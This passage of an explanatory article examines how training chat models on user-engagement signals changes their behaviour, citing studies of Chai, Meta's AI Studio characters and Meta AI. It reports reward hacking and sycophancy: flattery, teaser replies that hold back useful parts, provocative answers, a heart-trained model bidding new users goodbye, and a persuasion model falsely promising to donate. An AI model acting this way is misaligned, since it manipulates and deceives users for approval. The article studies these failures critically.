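# How training language models for user engagement changes their behaviour and their conversations

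## What engagement-oriented preference training is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to turn it into a chat model that answers questions. A standard part of this further training is preference training, in which developers record which answers people liked and adjust the model to give answers of that kind more often.

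The preferences can come from paid staff who compare answers under written guidelines, or from ordinary use of the product, as when someone clicks a thumbs-up button, adds a heart to a message, keeps chatting or comes back the next day. Records of such use are called engagement signals, and companies treat them as signs of interest or satisfaction. In engagement-oriented preference training, all or part of the reward, the number the model is trained to increase, comes from engagement signals or from judgements of how engaging an answer is.

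Much of what this training does may be useful, because people tend to like good answers. But they also like agreement, and they reply to things that alarm or annoy them. The question is how far a model picks up habits that exploit these reactions, and whether it keeps those habits when it talks to other models.

### The training loop

The best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a model that can already follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a large model that had not been trained to do this. When asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model gives the right name, then drifts into legal deadlines and facts about the calendar.

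The developer has the model write two or more answers to the same prompt, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. An annotator, a person paid to compare or rate answers, marks the best one. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and Lambert counts this among the main reasons preference data work so well. The mark only ranks the answers against each other, so all of them may be wrong.

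Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so the developer fits a reward model to the ones they have made. This is usually another language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

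P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula then gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible.

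A heart or a thumbs-up fits this scheme badly because it applies to a single answer, with no second answer to compare it with. The developer can instead train the reward model as a classifier that estimates how likely an answer is to get the reaction, and use that probability as the score.

Then comes the policy itself. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For each prompt x, training tries to maximise

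average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer from the policy π, and π₀ is the starting model. In words, this is the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting point. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the policy favours answers that the starting model would almost never give. The number β sets the price of each unit of movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the charge is there: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and without the charge the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

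This objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives A 10% of the time, the ideal policy gives A 23% of the time with β at 1 and 86% of the time with β at 0.25. As β falls towards zero, the share approaches 100%, even though more than a quarter of people would still pick B. Strong optimisation pressure, meaning a strong push towards high-reward answers, can therefore make a model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time.

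Running a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither. They rearranged the exact solution, which gives the best policy in terms of the reward, to express the reward in terms of the policy, as β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The developer can then train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The objective is unchanged, so a bias in the comparisons still affects the policy.

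Best-of-N is simpler still and does not change the model's weights. The system generates N answers, scores each with the reward model, and shows the user the highest-scoring one. A larger N increases the optimisation pressure and the computation per reply. Some developers then train the model on the highest-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling.

### Where the reward comes from

Preference training works the same way regardless of whose preferences it uses or what people meant by them. Developers can instruct annotators to reward accuracy, or a refusal where one is appropriate, but this is slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract, with perhaps six weeks of deliveries, costs about $500,000. Annotators' own tastes, including a preference for long answers and for agreement, also affect the data. And annotators are usually judging answers to problems that aren't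 their own. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta's chatbot, argues that real users have goals and values that expert annotators often do not share.

Explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, comes from the person who asked, but it measures approval only at the moment of reading and only among those who click. According to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), only 1–3% of users give thumbs feedback, and Han and colleagues found hearts on roughly 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. In the Meta production work that *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes, users often passed over a useful clarifying question and rewarded the concrete answer that came after it. Sincere feedback is also not always sound. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User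 Feedback*, point out that people like to have their views confirmed, that they rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and that they cannot see everything a chatbot has done on their behalf.

Behavioural data are far more plentiful, since everyone who uses a product either continues or stops. Companies can also record whether a user copies an answer, asks for another version or closes the tab. But these actions are hard to interpret. A user may send a second message because they are delighted or because they want to correct a mistake, and may leave because they are bored or because they got what they came for. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two statistical forms of the problem. First, users who don't click on or copy an answer don't necessarily dislike it, so the data contain no definite negatives. Second,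 some answers are more likely than others to prompt an action, whatever their quality.

Return visits come closest to what a business wants, but they are hard to trace to any one reply, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much more difficult to model. Even users' follow-up messages don't improve training consistently. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on the content of feedback in follow-up messages from two large collections of real chats. This helped on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex questions.

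Companies have good reasons to want these signals anyway. Williams and colleagues list three: the data are free and keep arriving, satisfied users use the product more, and a model can adapt to individual tastes. Han and colleagues make a more principled argument, that a chatbot ought to serve the people who use it and annotators are a stand-in for them. Lambert also treats user behaviour as a possible remedy for the gap between contractors' tastes and users' wishes, but warns that reinforcement learning is a strong optimiser and likely to exploit a more specific reward. The argument about annotators seems right as a reason to collect users' reactions, but it doesn't show that those reactions are a good measure of help.

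### Unwanted ways to earn a reaction

Every reward in this field is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. Training a model to increase a proxy typically improves its performance on the real goal for a while and then makes it worse, which Lambert calls over-optimisation. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward doesn't quite match the goal.

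For example, suppose a user writes, "I'm putting my savings into my friend's restaurant. He says I'll have it all back in six months. Smart move, right?" A sound reply would say that six months is very optimistic for a new restaurant and suggest asking for the accounts and perhaps risking less. The user might be grateful or might close the app.

One easier way to get a thumbs-up is sycophancy: affirming or flattering the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study the form in which a model endorses a user's false belief. In the restaurant case, a sycophantic reply would praise the user's courage and loyalty and call the plan great. The user wanted approval, so they would naturally react with a heart.

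Suppose instead that the company rewards continued conversation. The model might then reply, "There's one thing almost every first-time restaurant investor misses. Want to know what it is?" Many people would write back because the reply left out the useful part. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not deliver what the reward was meant to represent.

Provocative output draws attention through outrage, exaggeration, hostility or shock. Here the reply might say that the friend is a con man and that anyone who defends him is in on it. The user, furious or frightened, sends three messages in a row, and a system that counts messages scores the reply as a success.

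These categories overlap because sycophancy and provocation describe an answer's content, while reward hacking describes how the answer relates to the reward. Flattery that earns heart reactions without helping anyone is therefore both sycophancy and reward hacking. Flattery is well suited to a reward based on hearts, but an insult would need one that counts replies of any kind.

### From clicks to chatbots

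These problems arose in search engines and recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show, long before they arose in chatbots. Joachims (2002) presented a way to train a search engine's ranking on its users' clicks instead of experts' relevance judgements, which were difficult and expensive to obtain. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) used eye-tracking and manual judgements to test how reliably clicks indicate relevance. They found that clicks were informative but biased. Clicks were hard to interpret as absolute judgements of a page's relevance, but relative preferences inferred from them were reasonably accurate on average.

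At YouTube, the biases affected the videos people made. YouTube acknowledged in 2012 that its tools for suggesting videos had been built to drive views and had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, whether or not anyone then watched them. It switched to watch time, the amount of time people spend viewing. Four years later, company engineers still defended the choice in a passage that *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) quotes, arguing that ranking by clicks promotes deceptive videos that viewers do not finish. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos.

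Evidence from Twitter is firmer than that accusation. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared the site's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them. Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among posts people have already written, a language model also writes the content.

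Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with characters posing as friends, mentors or fictional figures, applied the approach to language models. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) considered annotators too slow and costly, and doubted that annotators could easily rank answers by how engaging they were. The researchers therefore took labels from users' behaviour. An answer counted as engaging if the user kept writing after it, did not press the button for a different answer, or both. They also tried star ratings, which were less useful, perhaps partly because 84% were the maximum of four stars.

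The app used best-of-N sampling, with a small reward model built on GPT-2 scoring four candidate answers from a larger chatbot built on GPT-J. The app then showed the highest-scoring one. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigned new users to different versions of the chatbot and followed each group for thirty days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
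|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| User does not ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

Choosing answers to prolong the conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, the share of users who come back. The margins of error for the two single labels do not overlap, so the difference is probably real. One engagement signal can therefore be a poor proxy for another. The paper's abstract links the retention gain to a rise of up to 70% in conversation length, but in the thirty-day test the best retention came with a rise of 16.8%.

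The write-up is rough, with "X%" in place of some figures, and the company was testing its own product. But the groups were large, with at least 10,000 new users each. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries and return visits, so their results don't show whether the winning answers were more flattering, more dramatic or simply better written. They did not change the chatbot's weights, and described their work as a first step towards training the policy itself by reinforcement learning. By 2025 Han and colleagues had done this at Meta, with heart reactions as part of the reward.

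## How a company turns user behaviour into a training reward

Meta used engagement-oriented preference training on AI Studio, a product for creating AI characters and chatting with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. It launched in the United States on 29 July 2024, with characters that gave cooking tips or affirmations, or answered fans on a creator's behalf (Meta, 2024). In August 2026 the company stopped people creating or editing characters, but existing ones still run and are moving to newer models.

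*CharacterFlywheel* describes Meta's work on the chat model behind these characters. Meta started from Llama 3.1 70B, its general-purpose model with 70 billion adjustable weights, and produced fifteen versions, V1 to V15, between March 2024 and March 2025. It developed the first seven before the launch, mostly with in-house testers, and released the other eight to the public. Meta used conversations with each version as training data for the next.

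### Breadth and depth

Meta judged each public version by two measures, taken over a one-week A/B test. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which the average user is active. Let Y(i,d) be 1 if user i engages on day d and 0 if not. With n users and D days,

breadth = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ (1/D) · Σ_d Y(i,d) ]

Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. Let S(i) be user i's total use over the week, such as the number of messages sent, and let A(i) be 1 if that total is above zero and 0 if not. Then

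depth = Σᵢ S(i) / Σᵢ A(i)

Suppose a seven-day test has three users. Ana is active every day and sends 200 messages, Ben is active on one day and sends 10, and Carl never opens the app. Breadth is 8 active days out of a possible 21, or 38%, and depth is 210 messages divided by two active users, or 105. If a new version gets Carl to send four messages on one day, breadth rises to 43% but depth drops to 71, even though nobody has written less, so the two measures should be read together. Meta reports the lift in each, which is the percentage difference between users who got the new model and users who got the old one.

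The company could not train on these numbers directly. A neural network learns by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the target, but engagement is non-differentiable, meaning that no formula connects a chat model's weights to whether someone opens Instagram on a given day. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a formula, but it does need a score for each of a large number of answers, and a week of use can't be attributed to any single answer. An A/B test takes seven days, typically uses 10% of traffic for each of its two groups, and yields one pair of numbers for the whole model.

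Meta trained on stand-ins for engagement that could score single replies, and used real engagement to check the result. Its researchers compare this to climbing a mountain without a map. The climber samples the ground nearby, estimates which way is up, takes a step and samples again. Too long a step can go beyond the area where the estimate holds.

### One full cycle

Each cycle began with conversations from the version then in use. Meta filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix. At least 10% of the samples had to be the opening of a conversation, and no character could account for more than 3%.

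Annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and chose the more engaging reply, as their guidelines asked. In some sessions they chatted with the character and judged each turn as it came. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. Meta discarded pairs in which the replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score replies by those features alone.

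People often disagree about what is engaging. When Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs, an untrained reward model matched a randomly picked annotator's choice 59% of the time, and training on the pairs barely changed that. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised its accuracy from about 67% to 71%. So people share some taste that a model can learn, but much of each judgement is personal.

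The preference reward model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula. By the end of 2024, it matched the annotators' choice in 75% of comparisons from recorded conversations and 65% of those from live chats. Reward models went out of date quickly, with only 50–55% accuracy on live-chat comparisons that annotators made after the models were trained. Guessing would give 50%. Meta therefore kept adding new comparisons, and accuracy on the older ones held up.

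Alongside this model, the company trained classifiers, most of them much smaller, to predict what users would do. It tried five signals:

- p(continue), the probability that the user writes again within ten minutes
- p(love), a heart reaction to the reply
- p(thumb up)
- p(thumb down)
- p(feedback), a written comment on the reply

Meta then used rejection sampling. For each prompt, it chose a suitable model from a pool that included a larger, 405-billion-parameter version, generated several replies and scored them. It kept the best reply only if the score passed a threshold. Meta ranked the replies mainly by the preference model's score, but also used p(continue) and p(thumb up).

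Meta used the winning replies for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the examples it is given. It mixed in safety data, examples of calling an image generator, and some of Llama's original training data to preserve general abilities. It then ran a small round of DPO, mainly to patch urgent safety and style problems.

The last training stage was reinforcement learning against the preference model. Meta first used an online form of DPO, then switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several replies to each prompt and makes those that score above the group average more likely. The switch raised breadth by 1.5% in an A/B test. Meta measured the KL penalty against a running average of the initial model and later checkpoints instead of a fixed starting model, so the reference gradually followed the policy as it changed. This kind of penalty restrains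 sudden changes more than gradual ones.

The choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with older versions. The first copy had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Meta also tried concentrating on prompts whose replies got low scores, assuming these were the hard ones. But the reward model gave systematically lower scores in long conversations, so this quadrupled the share of role-play and romantic chats in the training set. The researchers then switched to prompts whose replies varied most in score.

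### Why user signals only helped to select data

Annotators' preferences stayed the main reward because Meta could control their quality. It could write the guidelines, have several people judge the same pair and discard misleading comparisons. User signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. In a small study, p(continue) and p(thumb up) mostly matched the preference model's rankings of the versions, and they were the only two signals reliable enough to keep. The researchers still concluded that reinforcement learning would exploit them.

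Besides users' habit of passing over clarifying questions, the researchers found three other biases. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the classifier learns to score pleasantries highly. The researchers connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Approval rates also differ between activities such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a classifier can predict approval well by recognising the activity without judging the reply. Finally, users who are already happy are likely to approve of the next reply, whatever it says.

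These faults do less harm in rejection sampling than in reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling compares replies to the same conversation history, so a classifier that responds only to the history gives them all the same score. The winning reply is also one the existing model was fairly likely to write, because it is chosen from only a handful. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards higher scores over many steps, and can lead it to write replies that it would almost never have produced before.

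Earlier work at Meta and New York University suggests what p(continue) might reward if it had more influence. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an older Meta chatbot. They trained a classifier to predict whether the user would reply, then used it to choose the highest-scoring of twenty candidate answers. A language model acting as judge found controversial content in 24.5% of the chosen answers, against 17% for the ordinary bot. Unfriendly answers rose from 9% to 12.5%. Human raters did not prefer the new answers. When Pang and colleagues instead selected answers likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words from the user, controversial answers fell to 8.5%, and raters did prefer the result. BlenderBot was far weaker than Llama 3.1, but the bot and the method were the same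 in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the signal.

Attachment, as well as provocation, may keep users talking to a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of long chat logs, found that conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot made false claims about its own sentience. These are correlations, and a person who is already attached to a chatbot will both talk of love and keep writing. But a classifier trained to predict whether users continue learns from such correlations, whatever their cause. Meta's annotators and filters may have blocked this effect in AI Studio, though the company does not report testing for it.

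### What happened to engagement

The table shows each public version's lift over the previous one, with approximate 95% margins of error. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's, first on user prompts and then on prompts from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
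| V8 | −0.4% (± 1.3) | +3.5% (± 4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% (± 1.0) | +1.4% (± 4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% (± 1.2) | +3.8% (± 3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% (± 1.0) | +18.2% (± 2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% (± 0.4) | −2.9% (± 2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% (± 0.6) | +19.4% (± 2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% (± 2.4) | +11.2% (± 3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% (± 0.5) | +5.0% (± 1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

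Meta counts seven of the eight versions as improvements in both measures, which is slightly generous because V8's change in breadth was a little below zero. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 raised both measures by more than the margin of error. Still, the gains in V11, V13 and V14 are large for a product that already had many users, and they are not plausibly due to chance.

It is harder to tell how much of this improvement came from training on preferences. V9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate comparison with a text-only version. That is almost all of V9's gain. V10 began offering pictures unprompted, which Meta calls the main driver of V10's improvement. The tests of GRPO and of recent prompts are better evidence about training because the two models in each test differed in only one respect.

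Meta published no breakdown by type of user, so it is also unclear who was writing more. An 18% rise in depth could mean that most people sent a few extra messages, which would be unremarkable. It could also mean that a small group of heavy users sent a great many, which would be a reason to look for dependence.

### The failure of V12

V12, released in November 2024, had the best score in the series on user traffic. The reward model rated its reply above V11's on 70.7% of those prompts. But among real users, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%, the only statistically significant loss in the series.

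Meta attributes the problem to over-optimisation, saying that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. There was a warning sign in internal traffic, where the reward model favoured V12 over V11 on only 43.7% of prompts. Meta also used a second reward model, which compared the two replies directly, to guard against reward hacking. This model missed the problem, favouring V12 66.8% of the time on user traffic. Both reward models were trained on the same preference data and probably had similar weaknesses.

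Afterwards the researchers set a ceiling of 65% on a new version's win rate, with an ideal of around 60%, and decided that a large gap between its win rates on user and internal traffic should count as a warning. They also cite V12 as a reason for keeping user-signal models out of reinforcement learning. The case for the ceiling is weak, because two of the most successful versions exceeded it, V11 with 66.5% before Meta adopted the ceiling and V14 with 68.1% after. V12 stands out more clearly for the gap between its two win rates, which was 27 points, while no other version's gap exceeded 11. A rule based on the gap fits the record better, though it too rests on a single failure.

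Meta's other safeguard was to track stylistic features such as length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases. The team compared how common they were in preferred and rejected replies, then again after each stage of training. The reward model may have learned to favour a feature that is much more common among preferred replies. Some habits had become conspicuous by then, including "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", each at a rate of 3–4%. Removing such phrases from the training data and prompts reduced repetition in live traffic by 60%.

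In one experiment, correcting the reward model was not enough to stop a rise in emoji use. The researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the policy's tendency to copy the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and they began to clean the prompts as well. Another possible cause is that emojis tend to come with an excited tone, which the reward model could still reward.

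### How the replies changed

The characters became more cheerful and more compliant. The main text of *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Needless refusals fell from 19.6% to 14.6% on internal prompts. They also fell on user prompts, although the main text and the appendix give very different levels. The characters got much better at staying in role, and violations of their instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. Replies got slightly shorter, so the gains in engagement did not come from added length.

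The paper's account of emojis is inconsistent. The main text describes a spike in emoji use in V11 and V12, links it to V12's poor engagement, and attributes the later drop in emoji use to new annotation guidelines. But according to the appendix, 15.9% of V11's replies and 16.7% of V12's contained emojis, well below V1's 27.8%. V11 also had one of the largest gains in engagement, so emojis alone are unlikely to have caused V12's decline.

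Much of the rise in positive sentiment came before the launch. It went from 47.3% in V1 to 55.6% in V7, when training still relied on annotators and internal testers. A reward that doesn't include clicks can still make a model more cheerful if the people ranking its replies have been asked which ones are engaging.

Turning the model into a social character reduced some of its general abilities. V7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the score fell from 86.0% to 66.6%. Changes elsewhere were smaller, such as a drop from 83.6% to 79.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In V14, the MATH score recovered to 58.7% but the MBPP score fell further, to 55.8%, though most people who talk to a character don't need it to write Python. The comparison can't separate the effect of the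 reward from that of fine-tuning on casual chat.

Meta did not measure sycophancy, dependence or user welfare. Its paper mentions sycophancy once, when explaining thumbs-up clicks, and lists well-being among the product's purposes but reports no results on it. Meta did check replies against safety rules and required new versions to pass tests in which people tried to provoke bad behaviour. But none of the eleven response metrics it lists would get worse if a character agreed with a user who was wrong. Several could improve, because a character that applauds a foolish plan adds to the count of positive replies and avoids the risk of being marked as preachy or uncooperative for objecting.

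The results therefore fit two explanations. Meta may simply have removed the scolding and pointless refusals that irritate people, who then came back because the characters were better company. Or the characters may also have learned to flatter. A week of message counts is not enough to tell which is right. That would require a test in which the user is mistaken and the character has to choose whether to say so, along with a longer study of how people fare.

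### From single replies to whole conversations

Meta's reinforcement learning works on one reply at a time, written to follow a fixed piece of conversation. A reply that increases engagement five turns later gets no extra reward unless the reward model predicts that effect when it scores the reply. Longer-term effects influence training mainly through the A/B tests, because Meta keeps the training methods that raise engagement over a week. This optimisation is much slower, with only one result per test.

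In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcome of the whole conversation. This requires many conversations that start the same way and then diverge, which real people cannot provide, so they used simulated users. In one task, emotional support, the user counted as engaged if they had fully expressed their negative thoughts and feelings by the end. In the other, the model tried to persuade the user to give to a children's charity, and engagement was measured by the size of the donation, up to $2.

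The method explores conversations as a tree. At each turn the model proposes three replies, the simulated user answers, and the process repeats from there. Following every branch would soon become impossible, so the search chooses which reply to explore next by the value of

Q/N + c · √(ln M / N)

where N is the number of times the search has visited a reply, Q is the total reward from conversations that passed through it, M is the number of visits to the model's previous message, and c is a constant, here √2. The first term favours replies that have worked well so far, and the second favours replies that the search has rarely tried. When a conversation ends, its reward is passed back to every message that led there. Wang and colleagues then took pairs of replies to the same message, one with better eventual outcomes than the other, and trained the model on them with DPO.

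After training on whole conversations, the share of simulated users who counted as engaged rose from 64% to 80% in 128 conversations, and the average donation rose from $0.58 to $1.29. The conversations did not get longer, so this kind of engagement had little to do with keeping people talking. Best-of-N, which selects the best of several replies (here three), reached only 66% and $0.73, so training evidently applied far more optimisation pressure.

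There is little evidence from real people. Five volunteers used the support models for a week and produced 19 usable conversations. The trained model averaged 7.4 out of 10 for supportiveness, compared with 7.0 for the original. All the donations came from simulated users, and what persuades them may not persuade real people.

In one published training example, the simulated user has thanked the model for information about the charity. The rejected reply is "You're welcome!" In the preferred reply, which the search found, the model says it will probably give $2 itself and asks the user to do the same. The model had learned the task from conversations between human volunteers, who could have meant this. But a language model has no money to give, so the statement is false, and training made it more likely because it led to larger donations.

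## Reward hacking when a model is trained on heart reactions

The AI Studio characters learned mainly from annotators' preferences, and user signals only helped to pick training examples. For Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant, the company made a user signal part of the reward. Han and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF). The signal was the heart emoji, which a user can add by holding a finger on a reply and selecting it.

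### Predicting hearts

Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, but with Meta's traffic that is a large number. A heart is also clearly positive, and users who gave hearts were more likely to stay. Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how many prompts they sent and how often they generated images. A ten-percentage-point increase in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

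This doesn't show that extra hearts bring people back. Someone who enjoys chatbots will probably both give hearts and return, so a model that gets more hearts from the same people may leave retention unchanged. Meta's A/B test could have measured retention, but Han and colleagues report only the effect on hearts.

Meta trained a classifier called P[Love], built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Each of its million training examples contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. Meta chose the examples so that 10% had hearted replies. In later conversations, the classifier scored a random hearted reply above a random unhearted one about 85% of the time. Learning from single reactions instead of paired answers seems to do little harm, since it lowered accuracy at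 ranking answers by only 3% in a side experiment on public data. But P[Love] was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave lower scores to refusals even when refusing was right.

Han and colleagues then tested the classifier on ten earlier versions of the chat model. They averaged its scores for each version over the same 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with the change in hearts when that version went live. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so Meta could predict before a release whether hearts would go up or down. However, Meta had not trained any of these versions to raise the score, so the test couldn't show what a model would do to raise it.

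### What the training changed

Meta trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 for all three copies. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the "moderate" model and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one. At each step, the system sampled four replies to a prompt and adjusted the model towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three models and collected at least a million prompts for each.

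| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive model's 28% rise in hearts amounts to only 28 more per 100,000 messages, because the baseline gets just 100. The moderate model gets about 10 more than the baseline. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase is 19% to 37% for the aggressive model and 0.7% to 19% for the moderate one, which barely excludes zero. Both intervals assume that every prompt is independent, but one enthusiastic user may give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is wider and the moderate model's gain is in some doubt.

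Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. The loss is real, but less alarming than "16%" suggests. These percentages mean little because only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores matter, and here the gaps are 0.07 and 0.25. Taken at face value, they imply that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate model's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive model's about 56% of the time.

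Most obviously, replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their average length changed by 2% at most. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

### How the model learned to say goodbye

The aggressive model also began to end conversations for no reason. When users typed gibberish, it wished them well and said goodbye, and did so again on the next two turns. In one high-scoring reply, the assistant answers a user's greeting by saying that it was nice chatting and that it hopes they have a wonderful day. Both models trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

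This happened because users often heart a message as they leave, as with the thumbs-up on AI Studio. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Presumably the user had usually already decided to go, said goodbye, and hearted the chatbot's goodbye in reply. The classifier learned that farewells and hearts occur together, so training the chatbot to raise the classifier's score made it say goodbye to people who had just arrived.

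Goodbyes account for little of the rise in hearts, however. The share of replies containing "bye" went up by about two percentage points. If each of these extra replies had twice the usual chance of a heart, total hearts would rise by about 2%. Most of the 28% rise must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone or farewells that don't use the word. Someone who removed the goodbyes, the most visible hack, could easily conclude by mistake that the problem was solved.

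Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive model, because the moderate one didn't repeat its farewells. But the moderate model said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many follow-up questions. Some of the missing questions may not matter, since "How can I help you further?" is often filler, but others do. In another published example, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline's reply ends by asking what is on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply offers encouragement and a list of resources instead.

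A heart can reward the model for ending a conversation, but a reward for continued conversation, like the one Chai used, encourages it to hold something back, as in the teaser for the restaurant investor. Neither signal depends on whether the user still needed help, so if a company switches from one to the other, the model may just learn a different bad habit.

### Over-optimisation in general

Before anyone published on heart reactions, researchers had measured how a model's reward can keep rising while its performance on the real goal gets worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judgements by using a large reward model in place of people. They treated its score, called the gold reward, as the true measure of an answer's quality. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those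 labels, and optimised a chat model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

The curves have simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. The gain in gold reward is approximately

best-of-N: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

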